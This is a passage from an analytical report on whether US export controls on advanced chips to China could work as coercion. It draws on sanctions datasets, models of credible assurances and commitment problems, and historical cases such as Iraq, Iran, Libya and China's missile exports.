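These estimates apply only to coercion. The datasets contain much less about denial because their compilers wanted to know whether targets changed their conduct. Hufbauer and colleagues leave out most export controls on weapons and military supplies, and generally do not score how well such controls block the goods. They do include CoCom and ChinCom, the Cold War arrangements through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc and China, because those controls also aimed to weaken whole economies.

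The category closest to the stated purpose of the chip controls is attempts to impair a rival's military potential. The second edition counted 2 successes in 10 such cases. The successes were the two world wars, in which the Allies also defeated their enemies on the battlefield. The third edition cites the long history of Western controls on the Soviet Union as evidence that even close cooperation among allies does not guarantee success.

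Pape excludes embargoes on strategic goods from economic sanctions because they are "not contingent, and therefore not coercive", meaning that the sender does not offer to stop if the target changes its conduct. By this definition, the chip controls are not economic sanctions, because they resemble Rule A, the invented rule that gives Country X no way to get the restrictions lifted. Adding a condition like the one in Rule B would bring them within Pape's definition.

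TIES has a code for sanctions meant to "deny strategic materials", but its outcome categories record which side gave way. If a control kept every advanced chip out of China for ten years and Beijing conceded nothing, coders would probably record it as a stalemate or as ongoing. Either would count as a failure in the 27 percent figure, even though the control had denied China the chips as intended. The Global Sanctions Data Base does not break trade down by product or include denying technology among the specific goals it lists for sanctions.

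A success rate of a third, or of 6 percent, is therefore no evidence that chip controls fail to limit China's computing power. Judging that requires figures such as Rhodium Group's estimates of the American lead. The lower success rates are relevant if the United States wants China to change its military conduct. If it wants to exchange chips for rare earths, the closest comparison is the TIES data that include trade disputes and count settlements as successes. By that count, 41 percent of all cases succeeded, as did 56 percent of those with a known outcome.

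## Does saying what would end a sanction make it work better?

Overall success rates combine sanctions whose senders stated what would end them with sanctions whose senders did not. Hana Attia and Julia Grauvogel, of the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA), built a dataset that lets researchers compare the two groups. It is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether published conditions help. Sanctions with clear conditions have tended to end sooner and, in the American cases, to succeed more often, but it is much less certain that the conditions are the reason.

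### The termination dataset

*International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2021) describes 399 cases, covering all the sanctions that the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organisations had in force between 1990 and 2018. Each case pairs one sender with one target, so American and European sanctions on Zimbabwe count as two cases. The dataset is based mainly on the official documents with which senders imposed, extended, changed and lifted their sanctions, whereas earlier datasets relied on press reports.

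The dataset records three features of each sanction's design. A termination requirement is its term for a condition for lifting the sanction. A review provision obliges the sender to re-examine the sanction periodically. An expiry date ends the sanction unless the sender renews it. Only a termination requirement gives the target something to do. Rule B, the invented chip control that ends after twelve months of clean inspections, has a termination requirement but no review provision or expiry date.

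*Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019) summarised an earlier version of the data, covering 292 cases. The United States was the sender in 150 of them, and its sanctions lasted longest, at eight years on average. It also wrote the vaguest terms. Only 5 percent of American decisions had an expiry date, around 10 percent had a review provision, and more than a third of the American documents set no clear objectives. Most UN cases, by contrast, had both a review provision and clear requirements for relief.

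The vague terms of American sanctions may not explain their long duration. UN sanctions had the clearest terms, yet they lasted seven years on average, only a year less than American ones. EU sanctions lasted six years and those of regional organisations five. These senders also deal with different problems, which makes them hard to compare. The African Union, for instance, suspends a member after a coup until constitutional government returns. Its sanctions on Mauritania, Guinea and Niger had this clear condition and all ended within about two years. But the leaders of a recent coup in a poor country are also in a weak position to hold out, which may explain why those sanctions were short.

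In *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, Attia and Grauvogel (2023) used the full dataset to estimate how each feature relates to a sanction's duration. Sanctions with clear termination requirements tended to be shorter. Sanctions lasted significantly longer when the sender changed its goals or invested in monitoring, for example by setting up a committee or a panel of experts. Some of the causation may run the other way. A sender has more time to change its goals during a long sanction, and governments seldom appoint a panel of experts for a dispute they expect to settle quickly.

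The chip controls began too late to be included in the dataset. They would probably fit the definition of a sanction in *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (Grauvogel, Attia and Valencia, 2024), a set of visualisations of the data, but they would have no termination requirement.

### Ending a sanction and succeeding with it

A sanction can end because the target gives in or because the sender gives up, so a shorter sanction is not necessarily a more successful one. According to GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions*, senders had lifted more than 74 percent of the sanctions in the dataset by 2018, but fewer than a third of all cases ended with the target complying in full. For instance, the EU suspended aid to Sudan after a 1989 coup and resumed it in 2002, although the government that had taken power was still notorious for abusing human rights.

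A sender may give up and lift sanctions even when its demand was very clear and the target never met it. In 2003 the United States sanctioned more than 35 countries to make them formally exempt Americans from prosecution at the International Criminal Court. President Obama lifted sanctions of this kind on 44 countries in 2009, while they were still refusing the exemption. Those sanctions had lasted a little over six years, less than the American average of eight. If Attia and Grauvogel coded them as having clear termination requirements, these cases would strengthen the link between clear terms and short sanctions, even though the targets had not complied.

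Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, avoided this problem by studying compliance by the target and capitulation by the sender separately. They used a competing-risks model, which estimates the chance of each ending for sanctions still in force. Suppose 100 sanctions are in force in January, and by December five targets have complied and ten senders have given up. A study of duration would record 15 endings. A competing-risks model treats these as a 5 percent chance of compliance and a 10 percent chance of capitulation, and estimates what raises or lowers each.

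Targets were more likely to comply when their economies were in poor health and their politics were volatile. Senders were more likely to give in when they were politically aligned with the target or had a change of leader. China has a large economy and stable leadership, so these results give little reason to expect it to comply. The United States is not aligned with China, so it is less likely to give in, but each change of president raises the chance that it will.

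### Clear terms and success in 245 American cases

Oskar Hedman studied success directly in a thesis on all 245 American cases in the dataset. He tested four hypotheses about how a sanction's design affects its outcome, using a time-series cross-sectional analysis, which compares many sanctions with one another and over time.

| Feature of the sanction | What Hedman expected | What he found |
|---|---|---|
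| Clear termination requirements | More success | More success, especially for new sanctions |
| An institution to oversee the sanction | More success | No significant effect |
| Clear review provisions | More success | Less success, but not consistently significant |
| An expiry date | Less success | No significant effect |

The result for termination requirements is the best statistical support for publishing the conditions for lifting a sanction. It is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but the effect could still be small.

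The results for expiry dates and oversight are much less informative, because American sanctions rarely have either. If 5 percent of Hedman's 245 cases had an expiry date, as in the earlier version of the dataset, that would be about 12 cases. If 30 percent of sanctions normally succeed, about four of those 12 would succeed, or about two if expiry dates halved the success rate. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the analysis could miss a substantial effect.

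The result for review provisions is also weak, since at 10 percent of the sample it would depend on about 25 cases. If it is real, targets may be holding out until the next review, hoping the sender will lose interest. Or senders may include reviews in the sanctions they expect to last longest, in which case the reviews themselves do no harm.

Expiry dates and reviews may still be worth having, because they help a sender end sanctions that no longer serve a purpose. Portela (2025), in *Termination of sanctions*, credits expiry dates with making it easier for the UN Security Council to end its sanctions. She also observes that senders often leave some measure in place after a crisis is over, and that this habit persists where they have set no conditions for lifting. The EU's arms embargo on China, for example, dates from 1989 and has no expiry date or review provision. By 2019 it had practically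 no effect on European arms sales to China, but it was still formally in force.

### Do the terms cause the success?

A sender may find it easier to write clear terms when it wants something small. For example, it is easier to define a test for whether a government has released three prisoners than for whether it has stopped threatening its neighbours. Small demands may also be easier to win. Clear terms could therefore be correlated with success even if they contributed nothing to it, a problem statisticians call confounding.

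An invented example shows how large the illusion could be. Take 100 sanctions with modest demands and 100 with ambitious ones. Half of the modest demands succeed and a tenth of the ambitious ones do, whatever terms the sender writes. Senders state clear terms for 80 of the modest demands and 20 of the ambitious ones:

| | Modest demands that succeed | Ambitious demands that succeed | Total successes |
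|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sanctions with clear terms | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42 |
| 100 sanctions with vague terms | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 |

Clear terms appear to more than double the success rate, from 18 to 42 percent, although by construction they have no effect at all.

The timing of a deal could also make stated conditions look more effective than they are. Two governments may negotiate for years under a vaguely worded sanction, agree on nearly everything, and only then write down what the target must do. The target then complies because the two sides have already made a deal. But this would matter mostly for old sanctions, and Hedman found the strongest effect among new ones, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

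Clear terms could look most effective in new sanctions because they accompany smaller demands, which governments tend to meet early. But a real effect would look much the same. If clear terms help by telling the target what to do, willing targets would comply early and unwilling ones would remain under sanctions.

Hedman's estimate of the benefit may be too low, because the dataset covers only sanctions that senders imposed. In *European Sanctions Reconsidered*, a thesis on EU sanctions over democracy between 1989 and 2010, Guijarro Usobiaga argues that whether the EU imposes sanctions depends largely on whether the target complies beforehand. If clear threats persuade more governments to comply at that stage, the dataset leaves out those successes.

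Confounding seems the more serious of these problems, because the size of the demand plausibly has a strong effect on both the terms and the outcome. Statistical controls can reduce it by comparing sanctions with similar goals. But two sanctions listed under "human rights" can differ enormously in difficulty, and the negotiators know far more about that difficulty than a researcher can learn from official documents. So the evidence makes it more likely than not that clear terms help, but we can't estimate from it how much they would help when the demand is as ambitious as a change in China's military programmes.

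### What a better study would compare

A better study would pair sanctions that have the same sender, a similar target and a similar demand, but different terms. Researchers would judge the size of the demand from documents written before the sanction began, without knowing how the dispute ended. They would use only the terms the sender stated at the start, so that they did not mistake a nearly finished deal for a clear opening demand. They would count compliance and capitulation separately, as Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest did.

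Even well-matched cases could differ in ways that only the negotiators knew about. It would therefore help to study senders that changed their terms for reasons unrelated to any particular dispute. For example, if Congress mandated a termination requirement in every new sanction, researchers could compare American sanctions imposed before and after the change, using European sanctions from the same years to account for other changes in the world. The Security Council's adoption of expiry dates might permit a similar test of that feature, if its members adopted them as a general practice rather than only in easier cases.

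When several senders sanction the same country on different terms, researchers can't tell whose terms persuaded the government to give in, because it did so under their combined pressure. This makes it hard to compare terms using the more than 50 such countries in the earlier version of the dataset. A European diplomat told Attia and Grauvogel that people in Zimbabwe tended to confuse the EU's sanctions with the American ones.

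### Unclear demands on Iraq and Iran

Case studies can show how a target understood the terms, which the statistics cannot. The UN sanctions on Iraq between the Gulf wars and the sanctions the Trump administration reimposed on Iran in 2018 both did enormous economic damage without winning visible concessions. In *How not to sanction*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that both failed partly because the demands were too many and too large, and partly because the United States also wanted something it had not openly demanded.

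After the 1991 war, the UN made fairly concrete demands of Iraq, including that it return property looted from Kuwait and give a full account of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. But American officials also hoped that the sanctions would help bring down Saddam Hussein, and in 1998 Congress made his removal official policy. Saddam had little reason to satisfy the inspectors if the United States would keep pressing until he was gone.

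Saddam had another reason to hold out. Iraq ended its weapons programmes during the 1990s, but he saw an advantage in letting rival governments in the region believe it still had them. Proving that he had complied would have made him look weak, and a clearer condition would not have changed that. The same problem could arise with chip controls if the condition were an inspection that might show the United States how far China's weapons laboratories had fallen behind.

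The sanctions did better at limiting what Iraq could do, because they blocked imports of weapons materials and kept Iraq from rebuilding its military. Drezner therefore advises governments to decide at the start whether they want to coerce a target or contain it, and offers the Cold War embargo on the Soviet Union as the model for containment. His advice to state clear and feasible demands applies only to sanctions meant to coerce.

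The United States set explicit terms for ending its sanctions on Iran. In May 2018, two weeks after it left the nuclear agreement, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands that Iran would have to meet. Eight had nothing to do with its nuclear programme, including demands to stop supporting armed groups across the Middle East and to end all cyber attacks. Iran's oil exports fell from more than 2 million barrels a day in mid-2017 to under 300,000 by mid-2020. Over the same period, Iran abandoned the agreement's limits on its nuclear work. The time it would have needed to build a bomb fell from a year under the agreement to a few weeks in 2021.

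According to an analysis that Drezner quotes, leaders in Tehran believed that the United States had designed the demands to be impossible to meet, and that its real aim was to bring down the regime. Pompeo admitted that the list was "pretty long". This case is a poor example of unclear demands, because all twelve were stated, and a researcher who checked only for stated termination requirements would find plenty. The problem was that Iran's leaders could not meet them and stay in power. The International Peace Institute's *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* recommends that benchmarks for easing sanctions be "concrete and realizable", and Pompeo's list met at most the first of those criteria.

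Two failures can't show that clear and modest demands would have worked. Drezner calls both cases outliers, and a study limited to failures can't establish whether successful sanctions had equally confused aims. He mentions one success against a long-standing rival, Libya, which gave up its weapons of mass destruction programmes in the early 2000s. He also warns that a target will concede much less to a lasting rival than to an ally, because it expects to face that rival again. This applies to China whatever terms the United States sets.

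### The case for staying vague

A government might have good reasons to keep its conditions private. For example, publishing a condition limits what it can ask for. Suppose Beijing would secretly accept both inspections of its nuclear weapons laboratories and a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons. If the United States offers to lift the controls in return for inspections alone, it will get only the inspections. A government that does not know how much the target would concede may do better to let the target make the first offer.

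Another reason is that a target given a precise condition knows the least it can get away with. Rule B requires Country X to keep advanced chips out of its nuclear weapons laboratories. Country X could move the same scientists to a university, run the same simulations there and pass every inspection. With a vaguer condition, such as "no military use that threatens regional stability", the sender could object to the move. But it could also object to almost anything else, so Country X could never be sure it had done enough.

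Vague terms can also hold a coalition together, since governments that want different things can all support the same sanction. Their differences tend to resurface when they have to decide whether to ease it. While the EU was easing its sanctions on Zimbabwe between 2010 and 2014, Belgium wanted diamond companies taken off the sanctions list for commercial reasons, and the Netherlands wanted to reward modest reforms. Britain wanted to keep the sanctions because of continuing human rights abuses.

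Hedman's result counts against vagueness on average, subject to the doubts about confounding. Attia and Grauvogel (2019) also argue that ambiguous goals weaken the signal a target needs before it will change course. But neither work directly tests the argument about bargaining. The dataset is coded from official documents, so a sanction with vague public terms is coded as vague even if diplomats explained those terms in private, and any success it had would count in favour of vagueness.

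The two arguments about bargaining also justify only some of the vagueness in the chip controls. A sender can keep room to bargain by naming the subject of a deal and leaving the details open. For example, the United States could announce that it would ease the controls in return for verified limits on the use of AI in nuclear weapons design, without saying how strict the limits must be or how many chips it would allow. Beijing would then know what to make an offer about.

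## Why would a target doubt a promise to lift controls?

Knowing what to offer would do Beijing little good if it expected the United States to keep the controls anyway. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped the modern study of coercion, wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) that the threatened pain must "appear contingent on" the victim's behavior. A gunman who shouts "one more step and I'll shoot" also implies that he won't shoot if the other man stops. If the other man doesn't believe this, he has no reason to stop.

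A government that has already imposed a sanction, unlike one that has only threatened to, must promise to lift it and not to reimpose it the next time it wants something. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) quotes Schelling, who thought such promises especially hard to make believable without a long record of keeping one's word.

### When is it worth complying?

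A small model shows how a doubtful promise affects the target's choice. It has four quantities:

- V is the value of relief to the target.
- K is the cost to the target of complying.
- p is the chance of lasting relief if the target complies.
- q is the chance of lasting relief if it does not.

A target that complies can expect relief worth pV on average, and it pays K. A target that resists can expect qV and pays nothing. Complying is better when pV − K is greater than qV, which is the same as:

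(p − q)V > K

The chance q matters because sanctions often end without the target giving in. The sender's companies may lobby to get their customers back, or a new leader may want better relations. A target that expects relief anyway has no reason to make concessions for it.

| The sender's promise | V | K | p | q | (p − q)V | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 70 | Complies |
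| Doubtful | 100 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | Resists |
| Doubtful, but relief is worth twice as much | 200 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | Is indifferent |
| Somewhat more believable | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | Complies |

When a target resists, the sender naturally responds by tightening the sanction, which makes relief worth more. In this example, the sender has to double the value of relief to make the target indifferent between complying and resisting. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 is enough to make it comply without extra pressure. If p and q are equal, no amount of pressure will work, because the target gets the same treatment whatever it does. The sender would ideally have p = 1 and q = 0. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro made the same point in a short commentary, writing that America's foes must believe they will be punished "if and only if they defy us".

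*When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, 2005) identifies three ways a threat of sanctions can fail, and the inequality also covers these. The target may think the sender is bluffing, which makes q high. It may think the sanctions would hurt less than giving in, which means V is too small compared with K. Or it may expect the sanctions whether or not it gives in, which makes p low.

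### What does publishing the terms change?

Suppose the sender has not said what it wants, and the target has a one in four chance of guessing correctly. A wrong guess still costs K and leaves the chance of relief at q, so on average a concession raises that chance by only a quarter of p − q. With the trustworthy promise in the table, the expected gain falls from 70 to 17.5. That is less than the cost of 20, so the target resists even though the sender would have kept its word. Publishing the terms restores the gain to 70, and the target concedes. With the doubtful promise, publishing the terms raises the expected gain only from 2.5 to 10, which is still less than the cost, so the target resists.

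For a given demand, then, published conditions help only if they widen the gap between the target's chance of relief if it complies and its chance if it doesn't. They could do this by changing the sender's behaviour as well as by informing the target. A president would find it embarrassing to keep the controls after inspectors had certified compliance, or to lift them without certification. But that embarrassment is a weak constraint if the president can rewrite the conditions at will.

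For the chip controls, q may be as much of a problem as p. The United States eased its restrictions on the H20 and then the H200 without asking China to change its military conduct. Suppose Beijing came to think it had a 65 percent chance of getting good chips anyway. Even a promise it believed with 80 percent confidence would then be worth only (0.8 − 0.65) × 100 = 15, too little to justify a cost of 20.

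A clearer promise seems to have helped in Libya's case. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions because Libya would not hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libyan leaders believed that the United States, which can veto the lifting of UN sanctions, would block relief even if they complied. The Council later stated in Resolution 1192 that it would suspend the sanctions once Libya handed over the suspects. Libya handed them over, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

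Hovi and colleagues use the case to illustrate a target that learns its compliance will count. But the deal also moved the trial to the Netherlands, a compromise reached after Libya had proposed a neutral country. K therefore fell at about the same time as p rose, so one can't tell how much the resolution achieved by itself.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, each dispute is isolated from others. In reality, a government may refuse a good deal because accepting it would invite more demands, from the same sender or others. Todd Sechser, whose work Cebul and colleagues build on, argues that weak states sometimes resist strong ones for this reason, even when they expect to lose.

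The model also omits national pride. Sanctions can rally people behind their government, which makes it harder for its leaders to yield. One could include this in K, but then publishing the terms may raise K as well as p. Chinese leaders might find it easier to accept inspections they appeared to have proposed than to meet a list of demands from the US Commerce Department.

The model also holds V fixed, although relief may be worth less to China as its own chips improve. It treats both relief and compliance as all or nothing, whereas a government can grant only some licences or admit inspectors to only some laboratories.

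The most important simplification is to take the target's belief, p, as given. In practice, the target has to work out whether the sender will want to lift the controls after getting what it wanted. Political scientists have found several reasons why it may not.

### New demands after a concession

Many theories of coercion assume that a sender will stop once it gets what it wants, because sanctions and wars also hurt the sender. The political scientist Reid Pauly criticises this assumption in *The Assurance Dilemma*, the first chapter of a 2025 book on coercion. Pauly points out that a sender may benefit from continuing to punish a rival that has already conceded, because this weakens the rival further and may warn others. In 1975, for example, Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, argued for air strikes on Cambodia even after the release of the 40 crew members of a seized American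 ship.

The usual assumption seems especially weak for chip controls. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but officials who want the largest possible lead over China see those lost sales as a benefit to the United States. If China accepted a condition on military AI, those officials would still want to withhold the chips. A promise to lift a control that serves both denial and coercion is therefore less believable than a promise to lift a tariff, which costs the sender's consumers money and is worth little once the target has given in.

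A sincere sender may also have to use the same punishment for several demands, which Pauly calls entangled. In the 1970s and 1980s, other governments wanted South Africa to give up its nuclear weapons programme and end apartheid. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, internal documents show that South African leaders expected no relief from sanctions if they gave in only on nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad sanctions against apartheid.

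The US chip controls are entangled in the same way. BIS has justified them with several complaints, from nuclear weapons to surveillance, and a single licence requirement covers all of these complaints. If China opened its nuclear laboratories to inspectors, the United States could still keep the controls over surveillance in Xinjiang. Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand. That would be awkward here because the same chip can serve all of these purposes. The United States could instead divide the relief, for instance by allowing a certain number of chips to be exported for each demand China met.

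New disputes can also undo a deal. In August 2023 the United States agreed to let Iran use $6 billion of its frozen oil revenue in exchange for releasing five American detainees. Iran released them in September, and the money was moved to Qatar, which was to supervise its use. Before Iran had used any of it, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. The American government may have been sincere in August, but Iran had already given up the detainees and could not get them back.

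### Concessions that cannot be undone

If the sender breaks its promise, a target that cannot take back its concession stands to lose more than K, the loss from the concession itself. Suppose the sender keeps its word with probability p = 0.5, and q = 0.2. By complying, the target gains 30 on average and loses K = 20, so it should comply. But if a broken promise would also leave it exposed, at a further loss of 30, its expected loss rises by 0.5 × 30 = 15 to 35, and it should resist.

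Information is the hardest concession to take back. Inspectors who visit a weapons laboratory learn where it is, what it can do and what it lacks, and they keep that knowledge if the deal collapses. Disclosure may itself cause the collapse, because a government that admits to a secret programme may convince others that it is hiding a second one. The scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls this problem the cheater's dilemma.

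In Pauly's account, Iraq fell into this trap after the 1991 Gulf War. It told the inspectors only what it thought they already knew about its abandoned weapons programmes, and the United States was never satisfied. Saddam Hussein eventually told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In the model's terms, he thought p and q were both about zero. This is fairly strong evidence because he said it in private, whereas a leader speaking in public has a motive to blame a refusal on the other side's bad faith.

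### Successors and spoilers

A president who sincerely promises to lift controls may be unable to bind the next one. Pauly distinguishes between the fear that a sender will never lift its sanctions and the fear that it will lift them and later bring them back. Both fears reduce p. If Beijing sees a 90 percent chance that this president will lift the controls and a 60 percent chance that the next will leave them off, the chance of lasting relief is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent. If a second successor is also 60 percent likely to leave them off, the chance falls to about 32 percent.

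Whether relief will come at all matters more to the target than whether it will last. A few years of relief may be worth a concession, especially one the target can withdraw when relief ends. But a guarantee that relief will last is worthless if the sender will probably never lift the sanctions.

Other people with power over the sanctions, whom Pauly calls spoilers, may also want more from the target than the government making the deal does. In 1757, for example, the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of a British fort in North America and promised the garrison a safe retreat. France's Native allies, who had joined the campaign for plunder and had not accepted those terms, attacked the retreating column.

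In a democracy, the spoilers who could block a promise to lift controls may sit in the legislature. In 2017, for example, Congress limited the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia over its interference in the 2016 election. China has most reason to fear spoilers in Washington because, although the Dutch and Japanese governments control some chip-making tools, the United States decides whether Nvidia may sell its chips.

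### Power that shifts after compliance

A promise can also be unbelievable even if everyone is sincere and nobody leaves office. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) analyses the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it later. No court can enforce agreements between governments. If one government will be stronger next year, it will have a reason to ask for more then, and the other can foresee this today. Fearon argues that this problem can arise even between governments that have no bad intentions and keep no secrets from each other.

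Robert Powell extended this work. In a simplified version of his model, two governments fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. They share benefits worth 120, of which 15 arrive this year and 105 later. If they fight now, the declining government will end up with 60 and the rising one with 50, because fighting destroys 10. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 65 and 55. Next year, however, the rising government could win 65 of the later benefits by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the declining government at most 40 of the later benefits. Even with all 15 of this year's benefits, its total would be only 55, so it fights now and gets 60.

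In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell derives the general condition that bargaining fails if the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the rising government's prospects improve by 15, while peace would save only 10.

Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press them for more, and their refusal may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down in such cases, as they do when one country grows faster than another.

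AI could produce such shifts. Suppose China agreed to hold back its military AI in return for chips, while American AI kept improving quickly. A year later the United States might be so far ahead that it could demand much more. The United States has the opposite worry, since delivering a million chips would strengthen China and make it easier for Beijing to expel inspectors.

Relief can also weaken the target. Pauly gives the example of Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, whose sugar growers came to rely on American buyers under a trade agreement of 1876. When the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used this dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. Lutnick wants to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which would create a similar dependence. If Chinese companies again built their data centres around Nvidia's chips, and Chinese chipmakers lost customers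 as a result, a later threat to cut off supplies would hurt China more than the controls do now. Beijing might reasonably prefer no relief to relief that made it this dependent.

Powell doubts that shifts in power are often large enough to rule out every deal, because a government that is falling behind can usually spend more on catching up. But he and Fearon were writing about war, and refusing a deal over chips does much less harm than fighting would. The two sides gain less by agreeing, so a smaller shift in power could prevent an agreement. Fearon also notes that a rising state can limit or give away some of its new strength to make a deal safe, which is one starting point for designing relief that both sides find credible.

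### Why a stronger threat can weaken the promise

A sender that wants the target to comply will try to show that the sanctions will last until it does. Pauly argues that these efforts often make the target doubt that the sanctions will end even if it complies, and calls this the assurance dilemma.

Writing the controls into law makes Beijing more willing to comply only if it lowers q, the chance that they are lifted even if Beijing doesn't comply, by more than it lowers p, the chance that they are lifted if it does. Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.3, lifting the controls is worth 100 to Beijing (V), and complying means giving up something worth 20 (K). The expected gain from complying is (0.5 − 0.3) × 100 = 20, so Beijing is indifferent. The president then asks Congress to write the controls into law, and q falls to 0.1. If p stayed at 0.5, the expected gain would double to 40 and Beijing would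 comply. But the president now needs a vote in Congress to lift the controls. If that reduces p to 0.25, the expected gain is only 15 and Beijing refuses.

Leaders have good reasons to limit their own freedom to lift controls. *Ending Economic Sanctions* (Dorussen and Mo, 2001) models the end of a sanction as a bargain in which each government can use domestic groups with an interest in the dispute to commit itself to its preferred outcome. For instance, a president who has promised voters never to sell China advanced chips would lose support at home for backing down, which is known as an audience cost. In the model, such commitments improve a government's bargaining position but make the dispute harder to settle.

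Dorussen and Mo also considered governments that benefit politically from the favours a sanction lets them hand out. An American president who can decide which companies receive licences might value that power, which would give Beijing another reason to doubt that the licence requirement will go away.

Military or economic power can create the dilemma without any deliberate commitment, because a strong sender can carry out its threats and can also afford to break its promises. Cebul and colleagues tested this in a survey experiment with 1,028 Americans in March 2018. The participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily superior in the region. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam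 or had pressed Vietnam for more. The participants then judged what China would do and advised the United States how to respond:

| What the participants read | Belief that China would carry out its threat (5-point scale) | Belief that China would show restraint if the US conceded (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
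| China kept its earlier agreement | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the promise less so, as the theory predicts. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, so superiority still made people less willing to resist. A record of keeping agreements worked better, because it made the promise more believable without weakening the threat. The dilemma is therefore only a tendency, and a sender can partly escape it. In an earlier doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll Shoot, Comply and I Won't*, Pauly likewise questioned whether threats and assurances must always trade off.

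These effects are small, since each of the two factors explained less than 2 percent of the variation in how much people trusted China's promise. Ordinary Americans reading about a fictional island dispute may also reason differently from Chinese leaders making real decisions about chips. The direction of the results is probably more reliable than their size.

Cebul and colleagues add that extra power could do more harm than good when the threat is already believable, because it then adds little to the threat but still makes the promise less believable. The United States has restricted chip exports since 2022, so its ability to do so is not in doubt. Beijing can still doubt that the United States will keep the restrictions in place, and tougher controls might reduce that doubt.

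China also distrusted American promises during the Korean War. Cebul and colleagues cite political scientist Thomas Christensen's study of Mao Zedong's wartime telegrams. Christensen found that after US forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao dismissed American assurances of restraint and concluded that war was inevitable whatever Washington said next.

Pauly's evidence comes from attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes. Senders won some concession in 15 of 21 attempts, or 71 percent, while Pauly puts the usual success rate for American threats at 18 to 31 percent, depending on how one counts. But the 15 include temporary concessions and partial ones, such as cancelling a purchase or admitting inspectors, and the total does not show that assurances produced them.

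From detailed studies of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, Pauly concludes that concessions followed increases in the credibility of assurances more closely than increases in the credibility of threats. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, responded to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 by asking for assurances, and gave up his weapons programmes only after the United States and Britain had worked to provide those assurances.

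Iran is a partial exception. It scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, apparently because it feared an invasion, even though the United States had not tried to reassure it. This fits the inequality because a target will accept a very doubtful promise if V is large enough. If avoiding an invasion is worth 1,000 and complying improves the odds of avoiding one by five percentage points, the expected gain is 50. Access to Nvidia's chips is worth much less to the Chinese government than survival was to Iran's, so the United States can't rely on pressure alone to make up for a weak promise.

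US administrations have nevertheless favoured threats over assurances. Pauly counted both in the National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

Some of that imbalance may be sensible. Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, find that threats are widely useful, whereas assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them. Their model concerns a state that might attack but hasn't yet, and whose restraint the other side can often take for granted. But China has been under chip controls since 2022. To trust a promise to lift them, it would have to believe that the United States would give up an existing policy.

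## When have restrictions been traded for changed conduct, and was the trade honoured?

American presidents have given up existing restrictions in exchange for changed conduct several times. Two of the five cases here involve China, one over its missile exports in the 1990s and the other over American inspections of Chinese companies since 2022. The others are the easing of technology controls on India from 2004, and the relief that Libya and Iran received for dismantling or limiting their weapons-related programmes. For each case, this section describes what the United States restricted, what it asked for, whether it put the terms in writing, what each side then did, and what followed.

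### China's missile exports, 1991 to 2000

In the late 1980s Chinese state companies began selling ballistic missiles abroad. The United States wanted them to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement whose members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China had not helped write these rules and had not joined. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) reconstructs the bargaining from interviews with American and Chinese officials, and describes a decade in which the two governments made much the same trade three times.

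American leverage came mostly from satellites. A Chinese company could earn $15 million to $30 million by launching one, but an American-made satellite needed a US export licence to go to a Chinese launch site. The Reagan administration first offered such licences in 1988, after Deng Xiaoping gave a vague promise of restraint. It hoped launch fees would replace China's income from missile sales.

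In June 1991 President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions because Chinese companies had sold missile technology to Pakistan. He stopped new satellite licences and sales of fast computers, and barred two Chinese firms from buying American missile-related goods. American diplomats had told Beijing that it could avoid the sanctions by committing to the limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Beijing refused, but agreed in November when Secretary of State James Baker visited China. He was the first senior American official to visit publicly since the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Deng Xiaoping wanted to end China's isolation.

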